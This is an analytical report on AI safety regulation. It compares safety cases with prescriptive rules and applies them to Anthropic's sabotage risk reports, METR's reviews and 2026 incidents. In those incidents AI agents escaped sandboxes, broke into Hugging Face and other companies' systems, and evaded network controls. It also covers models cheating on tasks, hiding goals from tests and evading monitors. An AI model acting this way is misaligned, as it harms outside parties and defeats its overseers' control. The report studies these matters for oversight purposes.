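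OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025), from the industry's trade body, reports that 2024 was the fifth year in a row without a major hydrocarbon release. But HSE's inspectors rated 30% of the topics they assessed that year as poor or worse, according to Astutis, a training company. Operators can evidently go years without a disaster while inspectors keep finding weak controls.

### Leveson's case against safety cases

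After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people, American regulators came under pressure to adopt the British system. *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011) describes that system as requiring a safety plan for each facility, typically several hundred pages long. Nancy Leveson, who had advised the presidential commission on the spill, opposed the idea in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She later summarised her reasons in *NYTimes* (2014), a mailing-list thread named after a newspaper article.

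Leveson worries most about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so, and Leveson expects reviewers to have the same bias. She thinks most of the published safety cases she has seen are incorrect.

She also doubts that regulators can judge the arguments. If every company may choose its own methods, the regulator needs experts in each method who will work for a government salary. A European regulator told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand, so he relied on the companies' probability calculations. He had no answer when she asked how he could tell whether the calculations were right.

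A regulator would also need many more people. By Leveson's figures, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She expected that safety cases there would lead to inadequate oversight. She added that some American companies wanted safety cases because they hoped to avoid the rigorous procedures their industries already required.

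Finally, she noted that few objective studies had compared safety cases with other approaches, and that the industries with the best records, such as civil aviation, used prescriptive regulation. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, disputed how she classified these industries. He regards the documents that manufacturers submit to certify an aircraft as a safety case, because manufacturers negotiate with the regulator over what evidence a new feature needs, as with the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. He also noted that British law specifies in detail what an offshore safety case must contain. If Ladkin is right about aviation, Leveson's best example of prescriptive regulation also relies at least partly on safety cases.

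In a later message, Leveson wrote that she preferred an approach like MIL-STD-882 until engineers have better ways to tell whether a design meets a safety goal, though she does not claim that prescribed tasks work perfectly. She had just studied a goal-based standard for air traffic control, written and checked by a long list of experts, and found its supporting analysis "dangerously incomplete". Her finding is a strong warning about setting goals that nobody can check, but it supports required tasks less strongly because the hazard analysis that MIL-STD-882 requires can also be incomplete.

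### The defenders' replies

Defenders of safety cases accept much of this. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) acknowledges that pressure to show a system is safe can increase confirmation bias, and that a case written only to satisfy a requirement is likely to become "shelf-ware". Tim Kelly of York, who did much of the founding research, had pointed out by 2008 that developers and assessors differ in skill. He also co-wrote *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a cross-industry review that drew attention to the lack of empirical evaluation.

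The most detailed reply is *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, by a former HSE regulator who worked on the offshore regime. Wilkinson objects that Leveson gave no source for her claim that offshore oil has had much higher accident rates under safety cases, and says the published North Sea data do not support it. Those data start in the late 1990s, after the regime began, so they also can't show that safety cases reduced accidents.

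Wilkinson thinks submarines are a poor comparison. One organisation runs a few similar classes of submarine, while many companies run offshore platforms that are often unique. He argues that detailed rules can work for submarines but could not keep up with offshore platforms. He also points out that relying on a set of rules assumes, without proof, that anyone who follows them will be safe.

Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias is rigorous challenge by a capable regulator. Leveson would presumably reply that regulators are biased too, but a regulator does not earn money from the platform. Wilkinson also cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules improved hazard identification. Some organisations had never examined their operations so systematically. This evidence concerns working practices and does not show whether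 there were fewer accidents.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, researchers at York, concede in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. But they argue that most other safety activities lack good evidence too, so the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. Showing that they do no harm would not be enough, because the money for them probably comes out of other safety work.

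One proposed study would compare a safety case, a hazard log and the documents required by DO-178C, partly by counting safety events caused by software over five years of operation. The proposal suggests that a clearer and more rigorous argument might make very little difference to a familiar system such as an airliner's wheel brakes, but might reduce safety events for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft autonomously. If so, safety cases should be even more useful for frontier AI, which is less familiar still. Nobody has tested this idea, and an AI developer would probably replace its model several times before such a study finished.

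### What the National Academies concluded

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, compared ways of regulating industries where accidents can be catastrophic. In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), it separated two questions that the usual labels confuse: whether a rule targets a specific source of risk (micro) or the overall risk (macro), and whether it specifies what firms must do (means) or what they must achieve (ends). Rules for the AI model that could help attack hospitals might look like this:

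| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Run an approved classifier on every conversation | Block 99% of a fixed set of harmful requests |
| Macro | Keep a hazard log, or write a safety case | Pay compensation for any death the model causes |

According to a 2017 summary in The Regulatory Review, rules that require a safety management system are macro-means rules, though people sometimes mislabel them as performance-based. By the same reasoning, duties to keep a hazard log or write a safety case are also macro-means rules, since neither sets a level of safety the product must meet.

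The National Academies committee advised regulators to choose a design according to the problem, the industry and their own capacity to enforce the rules, and not to rely on simple lists of each design's general pros and cons. It added that, in practice, regulators tend to combine management-system rules with rules on specific risks. Cullen had also recommended both kinds for the North Sea, much as Buhl and colleagues do for frontier AI.

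### What the records cannot separate

Governments often introduce safety cases as part of sweeping reforms, which makes it hard to tell what caused any improvement. Rae (2014), another York researcher in the *NYTimes* thread, makes this point and adds that an industry's culture may matter more than its type of regulation. After Piper Alpha, the North Sea got a new regulator and new technical rules as well as safety cases. It also had many more inspectors per installation than American waters, which could by itself explain a difference in accidents between the two.

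Leveson argues that Britain's good record on workplace safety predates safety cases by at least 100 years. She reports in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* that management commitment is the most important difference between organisations with high and low accident rates. If so, companies with committed managers might do well under either method. Wilkinson doubts that anyone can separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of everything else.

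Choosing only the best examples biases the comparison. SUBSAFE shows prescription at its best, but American offshore drilling was also largely prescriptive before Deepwater Horizon. Anyone who counts the Nimrod crash against safety cases should also count Deepwater Horizon against prescription.

### What frontier AI would have to copy

Submarines, airliners and North Sea platforms stay in service for decades without changing much, so engineers can apply what they learn from one year's problems to the same machine the next year. The Navy could change its requirements 37 times because it was still building and running submarines that needed them. An AI developer, by contrast, may replace its leading model within months, and a fix for the old model may not work on the new one.

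Engineers in these industries also knew what they were trying to prevent, such as seawater getting in, gas catching fire, or a program sending the wrong command to a control surface. They can study smaller versions of these failures, as HSE does when it counts leaks that never ignite. Frontier AI has some equivalents, such as users who prompt a model into giving harmful answers. It is less clear what would count as a smaller version of people losing control of AI, because a model with hidden aims might give no warning.

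When the Navy introduced electronic fly-by-wire controls on Seawolf-class submarines, it set up a separate safety programme without waiting for an accident. Its engineers recognised risks they knew from aircraft, and they could apply that experience because the two technologies were alike. AI developers can draw on computer security in the same way, but no older industry has built a machine much like a frontier model.

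AI developers also can't copy SUBSAFE's record-keeping very well. A shipyard that knows the composition of a piece of steel can predict fairly well how much pressure the finished part will withstand. Training records don't yet allow such predictions about a model.

The regulator's power to refuse is easier to copy. The Navy can keep a submarine in port, aviation authorities can withhold a certificate, and HSE can reject a platform's safety case. Governments could give a regulator the same power over frontier models without waiting for better science. Leveson's objection about staff is also weaker for frontier AI than for 3,500 offshore installations, because there are few frontier developers. If there were five, a regulator with as many specialists as Norway's would have 20 for each company, provided it could recruit them on government salaries.

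## What AI developers have written and who could challenge it

Frontier AI developers already publish documents that resemble those of both traditions. Most large developers have a safety framework, which lists the dangers they will test for, the capability levels that concern them and the safeguards they plan at each level. A few have also argued in writing that a particular model poses little risk. Anthropic has published several such arguments and let an outside organisation criticise them, which provides early evidence of how well AI safety arguments withstand scrutiny.

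### Developers' frameworks and older standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford study, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for managing risk. The standards include ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and its AI version, ISO/IEC 23894. The frameworks and standards differ in the details, but both put senior people in charge and have the company assess its risks, compare the results with some criterion, add safeguards and update its procedures.

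| | Developers' frameworks | Risk management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | Mostly start from a fixed list, such as weapons and hacking | Call for a broad search, including the limits of what the company knows |
| Deciding how much is too much | Capability thresholds, usually in words and often unexplained | Criteria based on likelihood and severity |
| Analysing risks | Mainly tests of the model, sometimes with early signs that trigger deeper tests | Several methods together, but rarely such triggers |
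| Outside testing | Included in some | Rarely mentioned |
| Serious incidents | Some set up reporting channels | Not explicitly covered in the general standards |

The developers' most important omission is the step from a test result to an estimate of risk. A framework may place both hacking and biological weapons at its "High" level without showing that they are similarly likely to cause a similar amount of harm. An official using MIL-STD-882E would at least have to choose a severity and a probability, however roughly.

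OpenAI's framework covers a risk only if it is measurable and meets certain other conditions. Requiring measurability makes sense for a testing programme, but it excludes any danger that nobody yet knows how to measure. Meta's list of conditions is similar but does not include measurability.

The standards have gaps that matter just as much for AI. A developer could follow ISO 31000 closely without ever letting an outsider attack its model. ISO reviews its standards only every five years, and a developer may replace its leading model many times in that period. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the standards with the companies' frameworks, which would fill many of the gaps in the table. But both kinds of document mainly describe what a company should do, so the combined document still might not require an argument that the model is safe. The comparison covers only what the companies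 wrote, and they may explain their thresholds internally or fail to do what they promised in their frameworks.

### A process duty that companies apply to themselves

New York City's law on hiring algorithms offers some evidence of how companies treat a duty to follow a set process. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

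This does not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The duty applies only if the tool largely replaces or strongly influences a human decision, and the employer decides whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The law also doesn't set a pass mark. An employer can publish an audit showing that its tool selects far fewer women than men and still comply with this law, though other laws against discrimination apply. The public learns what the audit measured, but the law doesn't require anyone to conclude that the tool is fair.

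Frontier developers are easier to watch than thousands of employers because there are few of them and journalists follow every release. The evidence is most relevant to who decides when a duty applies, a question that comes up again in Anthropic's rules on outside review.

### Anthropic's case about sabotage

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an argument about whether its own models might sabotage people's efforts to keep AI safe. The company's policy would require such a case once a model passed a capability level that none had yet reached, and it wanted to practise. The report concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It focused on Claude Opus 4, the company's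 most capable model when the writing began.

Three general claims support that conclusion:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the claims about complex tasks and hiding are inability arguments, and the claim about goals is a trustworthiness argument. Bowman and colleagues did not think these claims were enough by themselves, so they also examined nine specific ways the model could cause disaster, such as planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the data used to train its successors, or copying itself out of the company's control. Much like a hazard log, this part lists dangers and estimates how far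 each safeguard reduces them.

Anthropic called the document a risk report because it described the existing level of risk rather than arguing that the company had reached a level set in advance. That is candid, but it makes the report harder to reject. A British reviewer can tell a contractor that its evidence does not show what the contract requires. A critic of Anthropic's report could show that an argument was weak, but had no agreed limit to cite as grounds for rejecting the whole case.

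### What the reviewer saw and what it changed

Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the case. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes its access in unusual detail. METR read the full text, including the passages Anthropic removed before publication, and a draft of the company's internal review. It also saw sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. It sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal its abilities, and followed up on five subjects.

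This access had limits. METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers to its list by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also could not publish the answers.

Anthropic initially said that it put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning during training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down a bad intention may learn to stop writing it down while keeping the intention, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring its reasoning. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the exercise had also supported changes to how Anthropic trains its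 models, to make their reasoning easier to monitor.

METR raised 23 objections in an earlier draft of its review, six of them significant, and 12 in the published version, three of them significant. It argued that a model might act on bad goals by something like instinct, without having to reason about them in writing. It thought the model might also recognise tests without any visible reasoning, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence about the model's goals. METR also said Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. It still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

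This was a far better review than QinetiQ gave the Nimrod safety case. But Anthropic's case covered models already on sale. If METR had rejected the conclusion, Anthropic would have been embarrassed, but the arrangement would not have required it to withdraw a model.

### A survey of 16 employees

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said that the model had not crossed the capability level that would have made such a case compulsory, but that it was becoming difficult to rule out a crossing with confidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR rated itself "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

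METR had several reasons for doubt. It expected the model to recognise that many test scenarios were artificial. It had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. If Anthropic's assessment had missed some misbehaviour, it could also have missed other, perhaps worse, misbehaviour.

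The main evidence that the model's abilities were limited was a staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But three had originally said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misread the question, but METR pointed out that the follow-up could have put pressure on them. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no from the start, about one in six of their colleagues could still have disagreed.

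This survey shows why an argument is useful to a critic. A log might have recorded the survey only as "capability assessment: complete". But Anthropic had to explain which claim the survey supported, so METR could say that the survey was too weak to support that claim.

Anthropic revised its sabotage risk report, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. In its updated review of the 3 March version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR fully agreed that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, but remained uncertain whether the model could hide such goals.

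Anthropic had settled some of the other objections in private messages, so the public has to trust that METR was right to be satisfied. In one message, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out a hidden side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at it than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

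### When the conclusion holds but the argument fails

Anthropic's broader *Risk Report* of February 2026 also covered the risk that its models might automate research and development, in AI or another field, fast enough to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in this section did not adequately support the claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had again relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI might greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

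METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own later tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

This result is a problem for anyone who wants safety cases to control releases. Under the British standard, an argument that doesn't support its conclusion is inadequate even if the conclusion is true, and the contractor has to repair it or explain the shortfall. Anthropic's model had been on the market for about three months when the review came out, and some of the evidence that ended up supporting the conclusion could exist only because the model had already been released.

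The review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report has the same weakness. METR (2026) said it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Weeks of public use would probably have revealed a large jump in the model's abilities. But by Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, they provide little evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, or about a model that waits for a better opportunity. A developer also can't use this kind of evidence to decide whether to release a model, because it only becomes available after release.

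### Who could stop a reviewer from publishing

The terms of publication varied between reviews. For the 2025 pilot, a nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic check METR's text before publication. Both sides informally understood that the check was for confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic could veto the whole review. METR disclosed this and said it had reworded one minor objection to reveal less about the model's training. It wants to limit future checks to confidential details.

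A veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it, because the reviewer knows which findings the company might object to. There is no sign that this happened, and the published review is not flattering. The public version of Anthropic's report had only five redactions. METR judged that disclosing those passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have published some information from one of them with little downside.

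METR assessed several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and the companies had no right to approve the publication. METR called this a meaningful improvement but warned that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

Reviewers with only the public documents can write what they like, but they can check much less. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent critique of how Anthropic assessed a later model's chemical and biological risks, encourages the company to work with third parties on new tests and independent risk assessments. Outsiders can see that a published test is weak, but they would need the company's help to run a better one with full access.

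### Anthropic's 2026 rules

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report describes the dangers, the evidence about each model and the safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also disclose noteworthy cases in which the company departed from safeguards it had described earlier. Anthropic does not have to publish a report with each new model, but a significantly more capable model calls for a separate analysis.

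An outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public version of the report omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's own officials or governing bodies decide whether the redactions are that serious, much as employers decide whether the New York hiring law covers their tools. As a partial safeguard, at least 200 employees see the full report and could object if the company called a heavily redacted version complete.

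The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors, can also request an outside review, and it has to approve the reviewer. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those doing the work must not be related to its staff or in a relationship with them. Their organisation's income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers get a nearly complete report, are asked to comment publicly within 30 days, and may publish anything that isn't confidential. On paper, these terms are better than the ones METR had in February, but a reviewer who wants to be invited back may still hesitate to be harsh.

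Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its policy's main procedures. This check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic has therefore adopted both models, with a regular audit of whether it followed its procedures and an occasional review of whether its conclusions hold.

Neither the auditor nor the reviewer can block a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

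Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to keeping its models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February, arguing that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite, defends the change and welcomes the risk reports and the move towards outside review. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on. Whichever is right, a safety argument has less force if the company can change what it has committed to do when the argument fails.

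Anthropic says the best approach for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. The Ministry of Defence plays a similar role for British contractors.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next report in August. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and reveals an unreleased model more capable than any the company had announced. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report describes the situation as of 15 July, a month before publication, and that the Trust had not used its power to request an outside review.

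After recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it wanted the estimate to reflect uncertainty. This is some evidence against Greenblatt's prediction that companies would use such documents mainly to look good.

The report also disclosed a missing safeguard, as indicated by The Next Web's headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reviewer could read a clear argument about those filters without discovering the gap. Somebody would have to check whether the filters were running on contractors' accounts, much as a mechanic could have looked for the Nimrod's fire suppression system. A task list that required testing every safeguard on every type of account might have revealed the gap sooner.

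The Next Web also reports that Anthropic asked its model Mythos 5 to review the report and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. A model can read far more of these than a human reviewer can, so it may well find inconsistencies. But Mythos 5 is one of the models whose trustworthiness the report assesses, so its approval should count for very little, though its objections could be useful.

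### Safety cases at Google DeepMind

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company develops safeguards and writes a safety case to show that they have reduced the risk enough. It makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body has judged the case adequate. For some dangers, it also reviews a safety case before using the model widely inside the company.

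Unlike Anthropic's reports, this safety case comes before the release and can block it. However, the people who can block it work for Google, and the framework does not require Google to publish the full case or give an outsider a vote. Google's internal review may well be excellent, but the public cannot tell. Outsiders have seen more of Anthropic's argument, but only after the release decision.

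### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly regulates process. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not require an outside audit or an official's approval before release.

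The law addresses conclusions only by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore be liable for inventing a test result, but probably not for sincerely relying on a survey of 16 employees.

Illinois' SB 315 goes further on outside checks by requiring annual audits from 2028. Their value will depend on what the auditors have to establish and who chooses them. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework could approve a company with a weak framework. If the auditor also had to say whether the evidence supported the company's conclusions about risk, the audit would be more like METR's reviews. Either way, a yearly audit would often come after a model's release, and the company might already have replaced the model by then.

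The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines the two models most fully. Developers that sign this voluntary code write a framework and carry out prescribed steps, such as identifying risks and testing safeguards. For each model covered by the code's safety chapter, they also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation invalid. The report is effectively a short safety case, though the code doesn't call it one, and its conditions resemble the expiry conditions that Buhl and colleagues suggested.

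The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, but a developer can skip it if, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a proper search doesn't turn up a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while there are few evaluators, but it means that a shortage of them makes it easier to release a model.

The AI Office does not approve models in advance. A developer normally has to deliver its report by the time it puts the model on the market. After that, the AI Act, the binding law behind the code, allows the European Commission to demand information, evaluate the model itself, impose fines, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Of the bodies discussed here, the Commission comes closest to a customer who can refuse the product. But if anyone could download the model, a recall would not reach the downloaded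 copies.

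## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of both models

In July 2026, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the model attacked the site while trying to complete a task. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past the company's network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家).

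These are the best-known cases among many. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half the incidents reached an outside party. He thinks the true number is over 80, though his company has a commercial interest in the problem.

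### What the earlier documents covered

OpenAI had already identified both dangers that combined in July. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists cybersecurity among its "tracked" categories, for which the company had mature tests and safeguards. It puts long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards in a separate group of research categories because they did not yet meet the criteria for tracking. A model that was good at hacking would therefore trigger required safeguards, but OpenAI was still working out how to test for a model that got around its controls.

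The timing of the safeguards was a bigger gap. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with High capability, but requires them during development only for a model with Critical capability. OpenAI first found that a model might be Critical in cybersecurity on 7 August, and that model was Astra, not the one that attacked Hugging Face. Judging from these dates, the framework probably did not require special cyber safeguards for the model in the July test.

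OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with California and EU law, is similarly limited. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The harm in July occurred before customers had the model, whereas both documents are mostly based on the assumption that serious harm begins once customers get it.

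OpenAI also seems to have misjudged which internal work was most dangerous. In August it wrote that its monitoring had focused especially on internal deployments and on frontier reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving a score. It had considered these the highest-risk work, but the Hugging Face attack came from an evaluation. OpenAI did not say it had considered evaluations safe, but its priorities suggest it thought them safer than the other two.

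OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports other problems that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Staff saw new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new evaluations.

Anthropic made a simpler false assumption, that the test machines were offline. According to TechRadar, the company and its evaluation partner misunderstood each other, and the machines were connected to the live internet. The models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. A mistake about a cable or a setting was enough to cause this, without anyone being careless about hacking in general.

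Anthropic argued in its earlier risk reports, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have dangerous goals. The July disclosure is only weak evidence against that claim, because a model that believed everything it could reach was part of an exercise could attack a real company without having a dangerous goal. This explanation is an inference about the model's motive, and a model may also doubt what its operator tells it. Still, a developer could be right about its model's goals and still let the model break into a stranger's network.

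### What each method might have caught

These incidents fit MIL-STD-882E's definitions better than the amateur attack on a hospital did, because that attacker intended the harm, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic did not plan for their agents to attack real companies. The American rule requires someone to accept a risk before any exposure to it. If OpenAI had followed that rule, an official would have had to sign to accept the risk of the July evaluation, even though no release was planned.

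The signature might not have changed anything. An analyst would probably have logged "agent leaves its test environment", because the danger was on OpenAI's research list, but she would have had to guess its probability. She would have guessed a low probability if she had trusted the sandbox, the sealed environment in which the agents ran.

Verification would have been the most useful part of the American process for Anthropic's tests. If a log lists "test network is offline" as a mitigation, an engineer has to check it, and trying to open an outside web page takes a few seconds. A safety case could have exposed the same mistake, because its author has to state the conditions the argument depends on. If both Anthropic and its partner had read the sentence "the machines cannot reach the internet", one of them might have objected. Either method would have needed somebody to look at the machines,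 as with the Nimrod.

The September escape is a harder test. By then OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks to strengthen and attack its research environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A log could have recorded the containment as verified, and a safety case could have cited the same work as evidence. Both would have been wrong on 20 September, because the model found a gap that the engineers had missed.

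Monitoring, a separate layer, worked better. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through the new system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

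The September result is stronger evidence than the replay of a famous attack. Engineers who run a replay know what to look for and may have designed the monitor with that attack in mind, whereas nobody at OpenAI knew in advance how the September model would get out. But this is only one escape, and the company's figures would not include any escape that the monitor missed.

The speed of the response also limits what monitoring can prevent. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expected staff to pause the activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within another 30 minutes. It later built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Even if OpenAI met these targets, an agent could have about an hour to act after a concern surfaced. A response within that time would have been more than fast enough in July, but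 an agent can copy a stolen password much sooner. MeriTalk reported that participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that such failures may unfold faster than people can react.

The incidents exposed outsiders to risk during evaluation and training, months before some of these models could have reached customers. A safety case that covered only release would have missed all of these incidents. They therefore support the view of Feakins and colleagues that the safety argument should start during development.

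### Ten practices from three agencies

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because a recent executive order directs them to. The practices have five phases: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The guidance they draw on, as listed by ExecutiveGov, is all about cybersecurity, so any resemblance to MIL-STD-882E is probably a coincidence.

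Most of the advice consists of tasks. A law firm's summary in the National Law Review lists giving agents only the access they need, keeping logs the agents cannot alter, testing one's own monitors by attacking them, and shutting down similar agents after an incident. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Before restarting, operators should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, such as by replaying it, as OpenAI did with the July attack.

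Only two of the 29 bullet points in the law firm's summary are about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One recommends that operators carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. The other recommends that, after an incident, operators record the decision to restart and the residual risk they accepted.

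They are important, though. Without them, a firm could complete every activity in the practices and never decide whether to go ahead, as it can under the controls for banks. They also give the federal text most of the American military sequence: assess, reduce, verify, accept and watch. *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), a Russian news report, calls the text a common checklist of existing methods, which is accurate about the methods but leaves out the decision whether to go ahead.

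The summary is less clear about what leaders have to be satisfied about. It mentions severity scoring, but not a score above which a more senior person must decide, or a requirement that leaders give reasons for being satisfied. One assessment can cover several runs. This saves work when the runs are alike, but a company could apply an old assessment to a new model, much as an Osprey's 2010 rating could still be in use in 2022.

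The definitions also leave out some dangerous events. A "control incident" requires an agent to take significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. Anthropic's tests are a borderline case, because an agent told to attack everything in a simulation, and wrongly told that it was in one, has arguably followed its instructions. A company that logged only control incidents might therefore leave out a break-in at a real company. This reading is an inference, since the agencies also define a near miss, and the Mitiga executive's complaint about the definition concerns deception by attackers, not this case.

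His main objection is that the practices are for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, and none of the outside victims on his list was doing so when an agent reached it. The agencies do ask developers to promptly notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, but a developer can't do this until it notices the incident. By his account, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days.

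### How much of OpenAI's safety case is an argument

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement-learning runs on its frontier models. It said structured safety documentation should come before such a run and ideally amount to a safety case. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI said it was hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

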